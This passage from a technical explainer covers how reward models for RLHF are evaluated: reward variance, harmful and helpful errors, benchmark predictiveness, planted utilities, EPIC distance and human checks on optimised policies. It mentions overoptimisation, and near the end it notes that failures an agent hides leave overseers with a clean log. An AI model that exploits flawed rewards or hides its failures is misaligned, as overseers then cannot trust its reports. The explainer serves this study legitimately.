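|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.02 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
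| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Probability of A after one step of size 1 | | 33.4 per cent | 39.0 per cent |
| Average true utility after that step | | 1.002 | 1.060 |

Both estimates range from −1 to at most 1, but nearly all of the flat one's range comes from an answer that the policy doesn't give. When steps are small, raising A's probability to any given level takes 50 times as long with the flat estimate. Larger steps would solve the problem here, but they help less if the estimate is flat on some prompts and steep on others, because a step large enough for the flat prompts may be far too large for the steep ones.

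Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time policy gradient needs to raise average utility by a fixed amount. However accurate the estimate is, the bound is proportional to the variance of estimated utility across the initial policy's outputs, raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it tenfold. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the estimates.

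They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a gold model as the true utility. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They also flattened the gold model's scores without changing their order, and put all the models' scores on a common scale.

| Source of the estimate | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
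|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 per cent | 63.0 per cent |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0 per cent | 75.8 per cent |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7 per cent | 76.2 per cent |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Flattened gold model | 0.111 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |

The flattened gold model raised true utility much more slowly than the less accurate models did. Across all the estimates, the gain in true utility after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with the average of the two. These correlations come from only a few estimates, one of which was built to be accurate and flat. Razin and colleagues note that other selections of estimates can give a different relationship between accuracy and gain.

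Variance affects the speed of training but doesn't show whether the policy is moving in the right direction. Early on, training on a learned reward model raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model did. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the learned models, and could fall. Another experiment compared four public reward models. The one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores but not in true utility, because it was inaccurate.

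### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy counts every misordered pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors by their effect on policy gradient instead:

| Error in the estimate | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rates a bad answer above the best one | Harmful, because the policy may settle on the bad answer |
| Rates a common bad answer as mediocre | Harmful, because the policy may stall there before reaching the best answer |
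| Gives the wrong value to an answer, but one below the policy's average estimate | Usually harmless, unless it is the best answer |
| Gives the wrong value to an answer the policy hardly ever produces | Harmless for a limited time |
| Rates a common mediocre answer as bad | Can help, because the policy no longer stalls there |

The earlier example of coverage collapse illustrates the surprising result in the last row. B is far more common than A, the best answer, and one step with the correct utilities lowers A's probability from 2 to 1.9 per cent. If the estimate wrongly rates B at 0, the same step raises A's probability to 2.1 per cent. Average true utility falls at first, from 0.820 to 0.818, but the policy is now moving towards A.

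Shang and colleagues prove that this can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer starts out rare enough. Their proof covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple policy in which raising one answer's score leaves the other scores unchanged.

Their result about rare answers guarantees that an error has little effect only if the answer's initial probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. In the earlier examples, D started at 1 per cent and still became the usual answer under strong optimisation.

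They used the classification to design a *harm-aware accuracy*, which ignores a misordered comparison if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average estimate. They then trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, again using a gold model as the true utility. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true utility better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so ignoring harmless errors evidently isn't enough to predict the outcome of training.

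In another experiment, they trained a model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for following just one sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. In other cases, giving partial reward worked better.

A successful training run doesn't prove that the estimate matches the true utility, because a policy can train faster on a wrong estimate than on the correct one.

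### What benchmarks predict

Benchmarks test reward models on shared sets of questions, so developers can compare models without training a policy for each. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. In one set, each question has several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. This set tests whether the gap in score between right and wrong answers exceeds the gaps among the right ones.

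Malik and colleagues then measured how well the benchmark scores predict performance in use. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance when the reward model was used to pick the best of 16 answers. Picking from 16 answers is only mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats, so a reward model that does well on this test may still overrate an answer that turns up once in a thousand draws.

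The link between benchmark scores and policy performance was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. This fits a theorem by Razin and colleagues that the best reward model for one starting policy can make another improve very slowly. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself.

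Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on the training prompts predicted the gain from training much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did. A developer who can collect only one set of labelled comparisons should therefore draw it from the kinds of prompts and answers that will occur in the policy's training.

### Planting a known utility

A developer can test the whole method by choosing a utility function, generating comparisons from it, and checking whether the fit recovers it. The experiments with gold models are tests of this kind. Pukdee and colleagues give a simple way to generate the data. Draw the losing answers from any distribution $p_-$, and draw the winning answers independently from

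$$p_+(y)\propto p_-(y)\,e^{u(y)}$$

If answers A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and are equally common among the losers, A should make up 66.5 per cent of the winners, B 24.5 per cent and C 9.0 per cent. If we leave out pairs of identical answers, A then beats B in 73.1 per cent of their comparisons, as the Bradley–Terry model requires.

If the method fails to recover the planted utility from as many simulated comparisons as the developer could collect from people, there is no reason to trust its fit to human judgements of the same kind. Success is weaker evidence, because the developer also chose the noise. A harder test simulates judges who overrate length or disagree with one another, and measures how far the estimate ends up from the planted utility. This shows which human errors would distort the estimate most, but not which errors people make.

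### Comparing estimates and measuring distance

A developer who does not know the true utility can still fit the estimate twice and compare the results. If the two estimates order a pair differently, at least one is wrong. The reward models in *DualEval* must have chosen different winners in at least 32 of the 195 coding pairs, because their accuracies differ by 16.6 percentage points. A developer could find such disagreements without human labels, but could not tell which model was right.

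Retraining on the same comparisons with new initial weights shows how much the estimate depends on those weights but, as with ensembles, it won't reveal that an answer won its only comparison by luck. Fitting separate estimates to two halves of the comparisons is more likely to reveal this, because only one half contains the lucky win.

To put a number on the difference, one needs a measure that ignores changes with no effect on how policies rank. Gleave and colleagues proposed one in 2021, called *EPIC* (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). For behaviour over time, EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes any potential shaping. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two results over a chosen set of steps:

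$$\text{distance}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the functions differ only in scale, an added constant or shaping, and 1 if they are exact opposites. When utilities apply to single answers, there is no shaping to remove. For example, if the true utilities of three answers are (2, 1, 0), the estimate (4, 2, 0) is at distance 0 and the estimate (2, 1.5, 0) is at distance 0.14.

The distance from the true utility depends heavily on how much weight each answer gets. For the estimate that is right about A, B and C but rates D at 3 instead of −2, the distance is 0.29 if D has a weight of 1 per cent, as under the original policy, and 0.83 if all four answers have equal weight. A developer should therefore calculate the distance on answers from the optimised policy as well as the original one.

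EPIC also needs two functions to compare, so it can measure how far an estimate is from a planted utility or from another estimate, but not from the unknown utility behind real judgements. Shang and colleagues observe that such measures ignore how errors affect the policy gradient.

### Asking people about the optimised answers

The most direct test of overoptimisation is to train the policy and have people compare its answers with the original policy's. If the policy has switched from C to D, for instance, about 11 comparisons are enough to detect the decline with 80 per cent power.

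In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine reward models each score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They then used DPO to train the same language model separately on each set of scores. Users of a public website compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes. Five of the nine were rated higher than the original language model, and four slightly lower. The best would beat the original about 55 per cent of the time.

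Accuracy on human preferences predicted these ratings best. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. But with nine models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.3 to 0.96, before allowing for the many measures the researchers tried.

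Results from fresh judgements apply only to the amount of optimisation tested. In the example with D, a developer who tested only best-of-six would have no warning about best-of-100.

### Which test detects which failure

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy, read against annotator agreement | Poor prediction of new comparisons from the same source | Errors on answers unlike those in the data |
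| Calibration | Margins that are too large or too small | An estimate that can't tell answers apart |
| Variance under the policy | Training that will be very slow | Training that moves in the wrong direction |
| Harm-aware accuracy | Wrong orderings likely to attract the policy | Much of what determines the result of training |
| Benchmarks | Weakness in particular skills | A poor match between reward model and policy |
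| Planted utility | Too few comparisons, poor coverage or a faulty fitting method | Human errors that the developer didn't plant |
| Separate fits to separate data | Dependence on lucky judgements or initial weights | Errors common to all the fits |
| EPIC distance | Differences that can change how policies rank | Errors on outcomes with little weight |
| Fresh judgements of optimised answers | Overoptimisation that people can recognise | Faults that people don't see or wrongly approve of |

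None of these tests detects an error that every evaluator shares, unless someone already suspects it. If all judges overrate B for its length, the estimate (2, 2.5, 0) reaches the accuracy ceiling and is perfectly calibrated. Separate fits agree on it, and fresh judges prefer B to A 62 per cent of the time, as predicted. An automatic judge won't reveal the error if its developers chose it for agreeing with these judges. Failures that an agent hides are equally hard to detect, because the people who check its work see the same clean log as the people who trained it.

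An outside standard can expose some of these errors. A program can check a proof or run a piece of code, and engineers can find out months later whether a repair held. But many preferences have no such standard, so tests of them can only compare one set of human judgements with another.
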